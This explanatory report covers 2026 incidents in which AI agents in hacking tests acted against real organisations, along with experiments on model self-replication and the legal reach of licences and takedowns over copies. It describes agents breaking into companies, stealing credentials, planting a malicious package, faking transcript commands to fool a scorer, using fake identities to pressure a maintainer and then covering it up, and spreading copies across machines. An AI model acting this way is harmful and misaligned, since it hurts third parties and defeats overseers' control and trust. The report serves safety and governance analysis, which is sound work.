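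However, OpenAI does not say whether any of the 956 secrets could have given access to the storage where it kept the weights. Greenblatt and METR could not determine this either, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security compromise and everything after 13 July. They searched about 1,300 transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages, but copying weights was not one of them.

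The investigators did find some support for the worry about logs. Agents had learned to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the scorer rather than people. They saw no agent successfully erase its past actions, but they could not rule this out for the days after 13 July, when agents had much more access.

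The weights probably stayed, but that judgement is based mostly on how developers usually arrange their machines, and no outside investigator has published a check. OpenAI could provide much better evidence by releasing a summary of its records of who or what had read the stored weights and how much data had left its network, as long as the agents could not have altered those records. OpenAI now lists detection of unusually large transfers among its network protections, but does not say whether it had this in July.

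Even if it were proved that the weights never left, an agent could have placed a harness on an outside machine with a stolen key to OpenAI's models, a possibility people raised in the same debate. The agents did take credentials, but the ones OpenAI describes gave access to Hugging Face's systems, accounts on other services and parts of OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI does not report that anyone used them to run its models from outside. If a harness had been calling the research model, it should have stopped getting answers by 25 July, when OpenAI halted inference.

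OpenAI's incident therefore mainly involved the model acting outside its test environment while its weights stayed in place. Stolen credentials and private files also got out, but there is no evidence that a copy of the model was running elsewhere, let alone sustaining itself.

### Anthropic's review and the UK test

When Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests, it found three incidents and wrote that Claude did not "exfiltrate itself" or deliberately try to escape in any of them. The tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems. This is also a developer's account of its own models, but there was less to check because the incidents involved only six test runs and Claude used basic techniques.

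Anthropic considered the first incident the most serious. The fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company, took credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

In the second, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials back to Claude, which used them to get further into the company's systems. Claude had no indication beforehand that the company existed. Once the package was public, it could run wherever someone installed it, with no further decision by the model, much like ordinary malware.

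In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

The UK test went wrong in a different way, because the agents had permission to use the internet. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran hacking exercises 122 times across seven models. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

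In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent created fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The activity had started on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

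As at OpenAI, later agents used what an earlier one had left. One agent posted messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same exercise and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and followed the instructions. This happened with far fewer agents than OpenAI was running, and with no internal message board.

UK AISI stresses that no model escaped its sandbox and that no agent tried to. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. The agents still went beyond what the institute considered the scope of the test, so this was an escape in the broader sense of acting outside an operator's limits. But those limits were not very clear, because the institute had not told the agents to leave real people alone.

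| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Agents got round the restrictions | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Actions outside | Break-in at Hugging Face and use of accounts elsewhere | Break-ins at three organisations | 19 actions against real people or organisations |
| Credentials | Taken from Hugging Face, other services and OpenAI itself | Taken from the victims | Agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left |
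| Files left behind | Notes, keys and private data | A malicious package, public for about an hour | Messages and code on GitHub |
| Weights | No statement on whether they left | Claude did not copy itself out | No agent tried to leave the sandbox |

There was at least one more case that summer. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had described the day before how a model awaiting release left its sandbox and posted to GitHub. OpenAI paused the model.

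### How far these incidents resemble data breaches

For Hugging Face and the companies that Claude broke into, these were data breaches in which an intruder entered their systems and took credentials and, in some cases, private data. Weak or exposed passwords made much of this possible. OpenAI's own software also breached the company's research systems.

The comparison works less well for the stolen data. In an ordinary breach, the thief usually wants to sell or exploit the data. The agents were trying to pass a test and had no further use for the data once their runs ended. It was still at risk, because they had put some of Hugging Face's private data, part of it encrypted, in public repositories on the company's own platform, where a stranger could have copied it.

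OpenAI could help the investigators by giving Greenblatt and METR the attackers' messages and more than a thousand transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Companies rarely get such records after a human break-in, and the victims of an agent running from stolen weights on someone else's machine wouldn't get them either.

The most serious thing the agents did in the UK incident was try to deceive a volunteer maintainer into accepting malicious code. If the maintainer had approved it, the code would have harmed whoever installed the software. That could have happened without the institute or the model's developer losing any files, so the incident hardly resembles a data breach.

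## Whether a copy can keep itself running

Nobody has reported that any of the 2026 test escapes left a copy of a model running on a stranger's computer. Researchers have deliberately made running copies on closed test networks and on machines they had set up themselves. Their experiments give some idea of how close a copy is to being able to keep itself running.

Nearly all of these experiments test whether an agent can copy itself when told to, so they are weak evidence about whether it would try without being told. They are also short. An agent can install a copy on a new machine in about an hour, but to last for months, the copy must also keep access to its machine, cover its costs, recover from faults and avoid detection.

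### Tests before 2026

A language model can't normally read its own weights, but *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent with access to the right files could copy its weights and start a new instance of itself. Early tests made copying easy. In 2025, Pan and colleagues gave agents running on Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's open-weight model, direct access to the machine they were supposed to copy the model to. According to Air and colleagues, the agents succeeded in 70% of attempts.

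RepliBench, a 2025 test suite by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides the problem into 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, copying weights out, setting up on a new machine and staying there for long periods. The tasks fall into 20 families, and in 15 of them Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. UK AISI found that models were good at obtaining computing power, for example by using cloud companies' websites, but struggled to set up copies and keep access to the machines. The institute also warned that a model might pass every task separately and still fail to do them all in sequence.

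### Palisade's experiment

Palisade Research's May 2026 experiment required agents to do several of these steps in sequence, starting with a break-in. In the main version, each run used two containers on a server with GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models. One container held the agent, a set of weights and a harness. The other ran a web application with a deliberate security flaw. After receiving a prompt to break into the second container and set up a full working copy there, the agent had no human help. Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 trials in all, varying the flaw, the wording of the prompt and other details.

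Each run had eight milestones. To break in, the agent had to find the web application, obtain a username and password, log in to the target machine and gain full control of it. To make the copy, it then had to find the model's files, get the weights onto the target, start an inference server and get answers from it. A run counted as a success if the copied model answered requests, even if it did nothing else.

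| Model running the agent | Weights it had to copy | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 11 of 59 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 77 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 0 of 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 1 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 |
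| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 47 | 3 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 85 | 42 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 46 of 82 |

The Claude and GPT models ran on their developers' servers, so their agents had no access to their own weights. Palisade gave them Qwen3.5-122B's files to copy instead. Claude Opus 4.6's 81% therefore measures how well it can break into a machine and install a different model, and doesn't show that it could copy itself.

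Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring ability, but it raises some rates a lot. If refusals count as failures, Qwen3.5-122B's rate drops from 19% to 7% and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 15%. For an open-weight model, the lower figure isn't very reassuring, because people can train the refusals out. The samples are also small. With 16 successes in 48 runs, Qwen3.6-27B's true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 47%.

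Claude had little trouble breaking in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but transferred the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two. Opus 4.5 also broke in every time it tried. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of its 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29, so almost all of the improvement between May 2025 and February 2026 came from the models getting better at moving and installing a large model.

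The open-weight models improved too. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy, while its successor of the same size did so in 13% of runs. When these models started on the copy but failed, it was usually because the transfer took too long or the agent reached its text limit. Palisade used general-purpose harnesses and did not tune them for the task, so a better harness might fix such problems without a better model.

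### The chain across four machines

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They saved the state of a target machine after Qwen3.5-122B had set up a copy there, then used that state as the starting point for an attack on a new target with a different flaw. Excluding runs in which they refused, the agents succeeded in 10 of 114 runs at this second step and 6 of 94 at the third. The copies refused the task in 327 of the 421 runs at the third step.

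They then tried a continuous chain, using the smaller Qwen3.6-27B on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers entered one prompt on the Canadian machine. The agent there broke into the American machine and installed a copy of its own weights and harness. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy there did the same to the Indian one. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

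This is strong evidence that an agent can copy itself repeatedly without human help under very favourable conditions. The prompt told the agent to replicate and named its target, and the researchers had arranged for each new target to appear under the same name. Every target had a single flaw that was fairly easy to exploit, and it stored login details for the underlying machine in a place the agent could find. None of the targets had the firewalls or intrusion detection that a company would normally use. Each machine also had suitable GPUs and enough disk space.

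Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted by Landymore, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected a company with even moderate monitoring to be a much harder target. Air and colleagues acknowledge that defences were missing. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding GPU servers that an agent can both reach and break into, but they did not test whether an agent could find them.

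### Later experiments

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues described an experimental worm that had to choose its own targets on a simulated company network of 33 machines. They released it 15 times for seven days each. On average, it put a running agent on 20.4 machines, and it took about five days to reach half the network. Each machine had at least one planted flaw, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall.

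Those copies were not fully independent. To save hardware, the researchers had them all send requests to a shared pool of GPUs. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the target machines, the worm set up its own inference server and a new agent in 22 of 32 attempts. Its harness also included tools built for installing copies, which Palisade's did not. Guan and colleagues added them because the model kept making mistakes when it tried to install copies without them.

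In October, Anthropic published a study of much cheaper hardware. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the company split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, because no single box had enough memory for it. In a separate test, Anthropic set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put a worm on one. The worm had to find the others, copy itself to them and get a working model running on each. When GLM-5.2 controlled the worm, it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) adds that stronger models could also complete the process.

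The smaller models that most concerned Anthropic completed individual steps but not the whole sequence. Leaving notes for later copies raised their success rate at the set-up task from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Anthropic estimated from past progress that a small model could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate its main claim. He pointed out that Anthropic's own software launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no password. Anthropic's paper acknowledges much of this. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reports that the paper treats the results as an upper bound because of the missing password, and quotes its statement that "We don't yet have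 a full rogue replicator".

Kurtzer's criticism is fair for current small models. But GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, did find the other machines and set up a model on each. The experiment is weaker evidence about household devices in general, since many do have passwords.

### Hardware

A copy needs suitable hardware for as long as it runs, which it can rent or take over. Air and colleagues give rental prices from May 2026 for the machines in their experiment. Qwen3.6-27B ran on one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, and Qwen3.5-122B ran on two newer H100s.

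| Copy | Rent per hour | Rent for 30 days | How long $10,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B on one A100 | $1–2 | $720–1,440 | 208–417 days |
| Qwen3.5-122B on two H100s | $5–8 | $3,600–5,760 | 52–83 days |

A criminal could easily pay these amounts to keep one small copy running for months, but the largest models would cost much more to run. Nolan reports that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, 5 trillion parameters would take up 5 TB. Each H100 in Palisade's experiment had 80 GB of memory, so holding the weights would require at least 63 of them. Renting those chips for 30 days at the same hourly prices would cost roughly $113,000 to $181,000. The copy would also be easier to notice, because few customers need that many connected chips.

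TV boxes are at the other extreme. Anthropic's 15 boxes cost about $825 in total, but Saxton gives their speed as 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes. Guan and colleagues' worm needed hundreds of replies to attack one machine. If an attack took 300 replies of that length, the boxes would need about nine days. Anthropic expected a population on such devices to grow faster, doubling every few days, but this is still slow for a worm.

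A copy that takes over machines, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, has no rent to pay. But few servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs, which limits how far a copy could spread this way. Air and colleagues expect that limit to weaken as capable models get smaller and GPUs become more common.

### Income

A copy that rents its machine has to earn money once its starting funds run out. None of the experiments described above required an AI copy to do this. The closest test used a program without a language model. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes the program, which rents a server with Bitcoin and uses it to share freely licensed videos. Every twelve hours, it follows fixed rules to decide whether to extend its lease or pay for another server and install a copy there. If it is about to run out of money, it sends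 what is left to the richest surviving copy.

The real program ran against simulated versions of the Bitcoin network and the server market. A server cost €98 for 30 days. With €10,000 and no income, the first copy grew to a fleet of 33 within 25 simulated days. Copies began to expire on day 49, and the last one went offline on day 153.

At €3.27 a day per server, €10,000 buys about 3,060 days of server time, however many servers share it. A single server could have run for more than eight years, but the fleet multiplied and used up its money in five months. The same arithmetic applies to AI copies. Copying protects a population against the loss of any one machine, but it also makes the money run out sooner.

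In a second run, Dogariu and Pouwelse gave the servers a simulated income and paused it whenever the fleet got too large for their computer. The population stayed between about 40 and 80 servers until the run ended after 510 simulated days. But they had set the income at ten times the minimum the fleet needed, partly because many simulated payments failed. The fleet's storage also cost about ten times as much as ordinary commercial storage, so real customers would have to place a high value on storing files that nobody can take down.

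This shows that a program can rent servers, renew its leases and reproduce if money keeps arriving. It doesn't show where the money would come from, and a copy of a language model would need more than this program did. Suppose a copy of Qwen3.6-27B rents an A100 for $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day. If it earns $40 a day, it will need 270 days to save the $1,080 for another copy's first month, compared with 30 days if it earns $72 a day. Honest work might not pay even $36 a day, because anyone can rent the same machine and offer the same service with the same free model at close to cost. A copy might earn more through theft or fraud, but nobody has measured that in these experiments, and victims would have a reason to look for the copy.

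### Upkeep

A copy can stop running because a server crashes, a lease expires or an owner shuts the machine down. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) describes a test in which agents ran as a service on a cluster of computers and were instructed to keep that service available. An automated process repeatedly reduced the number of running copies. To complete the task, an agent had to set up a separate group of copies that the process would not affect.

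Of the 21 model variants tested, 18 started at least one extra copy in some runs, but only seven ever set up a separate group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded most often, in 70% of its runs, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 40%. Others kept adding copies to the group that the process was shrinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely completed the task but went beyond three copies in 80% of its runs, which would waste money if it were paying for them.

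In the successful runs, the agents had instructions to keep the service running, and starting another copy is a normal way to do that. Liu and colleagues read too much into these runs when they describe them as escapes from an existential threat. Each new copy also came from a ready-made package and ran on the same cluster, so the agents didn't have to break in anywhere or pay for anything. The results are more useful as evidence about upkeep, which most of these models did poorly. They are also out of date, since the newest model tested came out in May 2025.

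Evidence from elsewhere that models are inclined to copy themselves also comes from special circumstances. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after being given information that someone planned to replace them.

Guan and colleagues' seven-day runs are the longest of the AI experiments described here. Their worm had some protection against failure, because a copy that lost contact with one GPU machine could use another, and surviving copies could attack a cleaned machine again. But the runs did not test months of operation, during which software would change, passwords would expire and defenders would learn what to look for. Even Dogariu and Pouwelse's simple program has a serious weakness, because it rents every server through a single company, and a change to that company's ordering system could stop the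 whole fleet from renewing its leases.

### Concealment

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes experts who doubt that a copy could stay hidden for long. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Air and colleagues agree that a copy leaves other signs too, such as heavy GPU use and network scans. But AI companies routinely move large models, and Palisade's agents used several methods to transfer the weights, so defenders could not rely on one pattern.

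Speed may matter more. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant, which found that organisations took a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. If owners find and remove half of the copies within 10 days, they remove about 0.3% of them per hour. At the second step of Palisade's chain, the agents succeeded about 9% of the time, and an attempt took roughly an hour. At those rates, new copies would appear far faster than owners removed old ones.

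That calculation assumes an endless supply of equally weak GPU servers, and owners who would notice an overloaded chip no sooner than an ordinary intruder. Neither assumption seems likely to hold. Still, the calculation suggests that a shortage of suitable machines would stop such a population well before slow human detection did. Household devices could ease the shortage, since millions are poorly secured and hardly anyone monitors a TV box. This is why Anthropic thought a population of small models "would be challenging to shut down", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

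Nobody has properly tested whether an AI copy can hide. Palisade's targets had no defences to hide from, and Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding its activity, so that their work would be less useful to criminals. A copy on a rented server has less need to hide, because the owner expects a customer to use the machine, but its payments leave a trail. A copy on a stolen machine leaves no payment trail, but it has to avoid the owner's attention the whole time.

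### Replication in safety frameworks

While models got better at replication, Anthropic and OpenAI lowered its status in their safety frameworks, the policies that link a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. But UK AISI continued to test for replication, and models' success rate in those tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

Air and colleagues report these changes without giving the companies' reasons. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's announcement of its 2024 framework, named two abilities that would require stronger safeguards, one of which was carrying out complex AI research independently. Anthropic may have considered that ability more dangerous than replication, or expected it to be a better warning sign, but its choice of thresholds is weak evidence for either.

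The case for the lower status was reasonable in 2024 and 2025. Even Opus 4, released in May 2025, could rarely install a working copy after breaking in, and a model as large as Claude would have been expensive to run anywhere else. The case is weaker now that Opus 4.6 succeeds in four runs out of five on an easy target. In its own October study, Anthropic also treated replication as a danger that might be only months away.

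The study and the policy may be compatible, because a company's framework governs its own models and the study was about small open-weight models from other companies. But a hosted model doesn't need access to its own weights to start a population of copies of another model. In Palisade's experiment, the agent that was by far the best at spreading Qwen ran on Claude.

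## What licences and takedowns can do about copies

A copy that can't earn money or hide can still run for years on the computer of someone who wants it there. Developers have two main legal tools for influencing such people. They can use a licence to set conditions on what people may do with a model, and they can send a takedown notice asking a website to remove a copy. Neither tool deletes a file from anyone's machine, so their effect depends largely on who has the file and what that person stands to lose.

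### Three kinds of licence

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy and adapt a work, and a licence is the owner's permission for others to do so, usually with conditions. In 2008 a US appeals court ruled in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* that copyright owners can use copyright law to enforce the conditions in an open-source software licence. Model developers adopted this licensing system from software.

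Permissive licences impose the fewest conditions, and the two common ones, Apache and MIT, don't limit what people use a model for. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the Apache licence on 223 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, and the MIT licence on 63. The MIT licence lets people deal in the material "without restriction", as long as they keep the notices. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), anyone who passes on material under these licences has to include the licence text, a copyright notice and credit to earlier authors.

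Meta writes its own terms for its Llama models. The Llama 2 terms banned people from using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model", as quoted in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024). Meta dropped that ban in Llama 3.1 but required the names of derived models to begin with "Llama". Meta also forbids uses such as harassment and fraud. The Llama 3.2 terms rule out any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", so making a fork without the model's safety training would breach them.

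Responsible AI licences (RAILs) let people share a model freely but ban particular uses. The licence for the image model Stable Diffusion, for example, bans using it "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". BigCode, a project that published a coding model, tried to extend such bans to people who get the model from another user. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) explains that anyone who shares the model, or a modified version, must "include the same set of use restrictions or a similar one" in their own agreement.

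RAILs have remained a minority choice. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) found them on 24.0% of licensed model repositories on Hugging Face in January 2024. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) later reported 12.1% of models, though the two percentages may be shares of different totals. Of Chae and colleagues' 500 popular models, 89 had a custom licence with rules on use, a category that includes Llama's terms and the RAILs.

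Some developers want both a permissive licence and limits on use. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models under the Apache licence. It also has a usage policy, but neither the licence nor the models' Hugging Face pages mention it. Chae and colleagues argue that the Apache licence grants rights too broad to allow further limits. If so, the policy states Alibaba's wishes but gives the company little power to enforce them.

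### Whether copyright covers weights

A developer can license only the rights it has, and Henderson and Lemley think US copyright probably doesn't cover weights. The US Copyright Office won't register material that a machine produces without creative input from a person. A developer chooses the training data and methods, but an automated process calculates the weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody picked individually. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output.

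Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros in which ordinary programs are distributed, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, and nobody wrote the weights. They accept that developers have some control over the result, since researchers have trained models to take a particular political viewpoint. But they liken this control to a customer's instructions to a commissioned artist, which don't make the customer the author.

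This argument is persuasive, but courts may not accept it. Chae and colleagues also think protection is unlikely, but note that there is "no settled precedent". Henderson and Lemley mainly analyse the United States, though they cite scholars who reached similar conclusions about Canada and the European Union.

Developers have other arguments, but these look weaker. One is that the weights are a protected compilation of the training data. US law requires some creativity in the selection, and taking whatever is available on the internet is unlikely to qualify. Developers have a better copyright claim to the software that runs a model, but a user can switch to different software.

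A developer could also argue that the weights contain copies of works it owns, which the model memorised during training. That argument would support the authors who are suing AI companies for the same kind of copying. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds that the US Copyright Act doesn't settle whether weights are a copy of the works used in training. If courts decide that they are, novelists and newspapers might have a stronger copyright claim over a circulating model than the company that trained it.

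Jewitt and colleagues cite two 2025 rulings, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, that reached different conclusions about whether training on others' work was fair use. Neither settles whether a developer owns copyright in the resulting weights. If the developer doesn't, it can't use copyright to enforce a RAIL or Meta's terms, and people wouldn't need the permission that an MIT licence gives them.

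### Whether the terms bind anyone

Without copyright, a developer can rely on a contract, but it binds only the people who agreed to it. For example, people must click to accept Meta's terms before downloading Llama from its official repository. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model called Larch in the same way. Ana accepts the terms, downloads Larch and posts it on another site, where Ben gets it without seeing any terms. The developer may have a claim against Ana if she broke the agreement, but it has no contract with Ben. A Responsible AI License (RAIL) addresses this by requiring Ana to pass the restrictions on to him, which works only if she does. A thief who copied the weights from the developer's servers wouldn't have agreed to any terms either.

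Even Ana might not be bound by all of the terms. US courts disagree about whether a contract can forbid copying that copyright law allows. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court enforced such a contract. In 2022, another rejected the lyrics site Genius's attempt to stop Google from copying its transcriptions, because Genius was using its terms of service to claim a right that belonged to copyright owners. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the least likely to be enforced under the second approach. They think bans on harmful uses, such as impersonating people, have a better chance because they concern the purpose of the copying.

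Other laws don't clearly help. Henderson and Lemley doubt that removing safety training from a downloaded model counts as hacking, since the user already has lawful access to the whole model. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which also governs takedown notices in the United States, forbids people to break digital locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office said in 2024 that getting round a model's safeguards doesn't break this rule. Google sued a company under the same part of the DMCA for copying its search results. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that a judge had dismissed the case, though Google may refile it. The case wasn't about model weights, but it gives developers little reason to try the same approach.

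A developer would also have to discover the breach and decide to sue. It can't see what Ben does on his own computer. In late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use, despite clear evidence of misuse. Licences for open image models almost always ban sexual images of people who haven't consented, but San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a developer, sued companies over such images. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that people had used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

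Cost alone doesn't explain this, since some of these developers are among the richest companies in the world. Many of them trained their models on material from websites whose terms forbade it. A developer that sued Ana would risk a ruling that such terms are invalid, or would help to establish that they are valid and then face similar claims itself.

### How terms disappear as models spread

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether software follows the licences of the AI models it uses. The researchers collected licence information for about 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, picked 9,112 popular ones and searched GitHub for software that used them, which led to 136,375 code repositories. They compared each model's licence with that of the software. Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 35.5% broke the model's terms by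 their rules. In 84.9% of these violations, the model had an AI-specific licence, such as a RAIL, and the application had a permissive one.

| Model's licence | Applications with the same kind of licence |
|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% |
| Copyleft (modified versions must stay open) | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| Share-alike (a weaker form of copyleft) | 1.7% |
| AI-specific | 0.4% |

Of all the repositories' licences, 91.1% were permissive, whatever the model's licence was. This suggests that most programmers chose MIT or Apache out of habit, without considering the model, which would explain the apparently good compliance with permissive licences. Jewitt and colleagues found another licence that would have complied for 86.4% of the conflicts, which also points to carelessness more than defiance.

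The 35.5% depends heavily on how Jewitt and colleagues defined a violation. They counted any application whose licence omitted the model's restrictions. Under the European Commission's compatibility rules, which don't cover the special terms of AI licences, the figure for the same stage was 3.2%. They identified applications by looking for code that loads a model, but a repository can contain such code without the weights, and its MIT licence may be meant to cover only the programmer's own work. The study is therefore strong evidence that people who look at an application's licence often won't learn about the model's restrictions, but weaker evidence that a third of these applications are illegal.

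Licence terms also change when people make new models from old ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced families of models on Hugging Face and found that licences tended to drift from restrictive to permissive. Of the eight licences that usually came earliest in a family, seven were restrictive, mainly versions of the Llama, Gemma and OpenRAIL terms. Someone who finds a later model under an MIT licence may not know that its ancestor's licence was restrictive.

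Even the few duties in permissive licences are often not met. In a 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues checked 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8% lacked the licence text. When a model had both the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice. They warn that a model without the licence text may legally revert to ordinary copyright, so that only its author may copy it, but this would follow only if copyright covers the weights.

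### What happened to one takedown notice

The Claude Code leak of March 2026 shows how a takedown works in practice. The leaked files were part of a harness, and Anthropic probably had a stronger claim to own them than it would have to own model weights. But wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* questioned whether copyright covered code that AI had helped to write.

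Under the DMCA, a copyright owner can send a website a notice asking it to remove infringing material. A site that complies promptly is generally not liable for what its users posted, and the users can contest the notice. GitHub received a notice about Anthropic's code late on 31 March, the day the leak became public. The notice listed one repository and nearly 100 copies of it, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*.

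GitHub took down far more than that, disabling a network of about 8,100 connected repositories, many of them legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had published on purpose. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that a developer known as Theo lost a repository that contained none of the leaked code. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz called this an abuse of the DMCA. PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports that Anthropic then cut the request back to one repository and 96 copies, and the legitimate repositories came back.

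By then, notices to GitHub could not remove every copy, because some people had stored the code on decentralised platforms that don't respond to takedown notices. A Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had also rewritten the core of the program. Copyright protects the text of a program but not the ideas behind it, so a genuine rewrite is much harder to remove than a copy. Ars Technica wrote that Anthropic still faced an "extreme uphill battle" to limit the spread.

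Within about a day, the notice made the original files harder to find on the site where most programmers would look first. But a company that acts this fast has little time to check which copies are infringing, and Theo's case suggests that the host may not check either.

### Whom a takedown can reach

Takedowns work best against hosts that want to stay within the law. A host can act on a notice without waiting for a court to decide whether copyright covers weights. Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes Hugging Face's public list of takedown requests, which had ten entries by November 2023. In one case, Hugging Face staff justified a removal by citing a section of the underlying project's licence, so a licence can have some effect even if it is never tested in court.

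Hosts can also remove models under their own rules, without a request from a developer. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November that Hugging Face had removed a model marketed for cyberattacks. But in July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed their safeguards, and many were still there. Some of these models may be harmless, and some researchers need models without filters, so a host can't simply delete every model with such a label.

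A company that builds a product on a model is easier to pressure than most users. It has an address, money it could lose in court, and perhaps customers who ask about its licences. A lawyer's letter may be enough to make it switch to another model, especially if a similar one is available under a permissive licence.

Anonymous users have much less to fear from licences and takedowns. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up on its takedown notices for LLaMA as the copies multiplied and some recipients contested them. Removing the best-known copies may still keep a model from casual users, who won't search for long.

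A **self-running copy** has no operator who could accept a licence or answer a letter. If Larch's developer learned which cloud company was renting a server to the copy, it could send that company a takedown notice, and the company could shut the server down. But the company could do this under its own terms of service once it knew what its customer was, whether or not copyright covers weights. If the copy were a Qwen model under the Apache licence, running wouldn't breach that licence.

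### The case for licences

Defenders of licences can accept most of this and still want developers to use them. Laws against fraud don't stop every fraudster either, but they affect how ordinary businesses behave. Henderson and Lemley, who doubt that courts will enforce most of these terms, agree that corporate users may follow them to avoid a long and expensive lawsuit. They also cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to a contract even if a court wouldn't enforce it.

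AI researchers often take the terms seriously too. Henderson and Lemley mention a news report that a prominent researcher left Google because the company had trained a model on ChatGPT's answers, against OpenAI's terms. Google denied it, and the researcher later returned. The story still suggests that a rule can influence people inside a company without a lawsuit.

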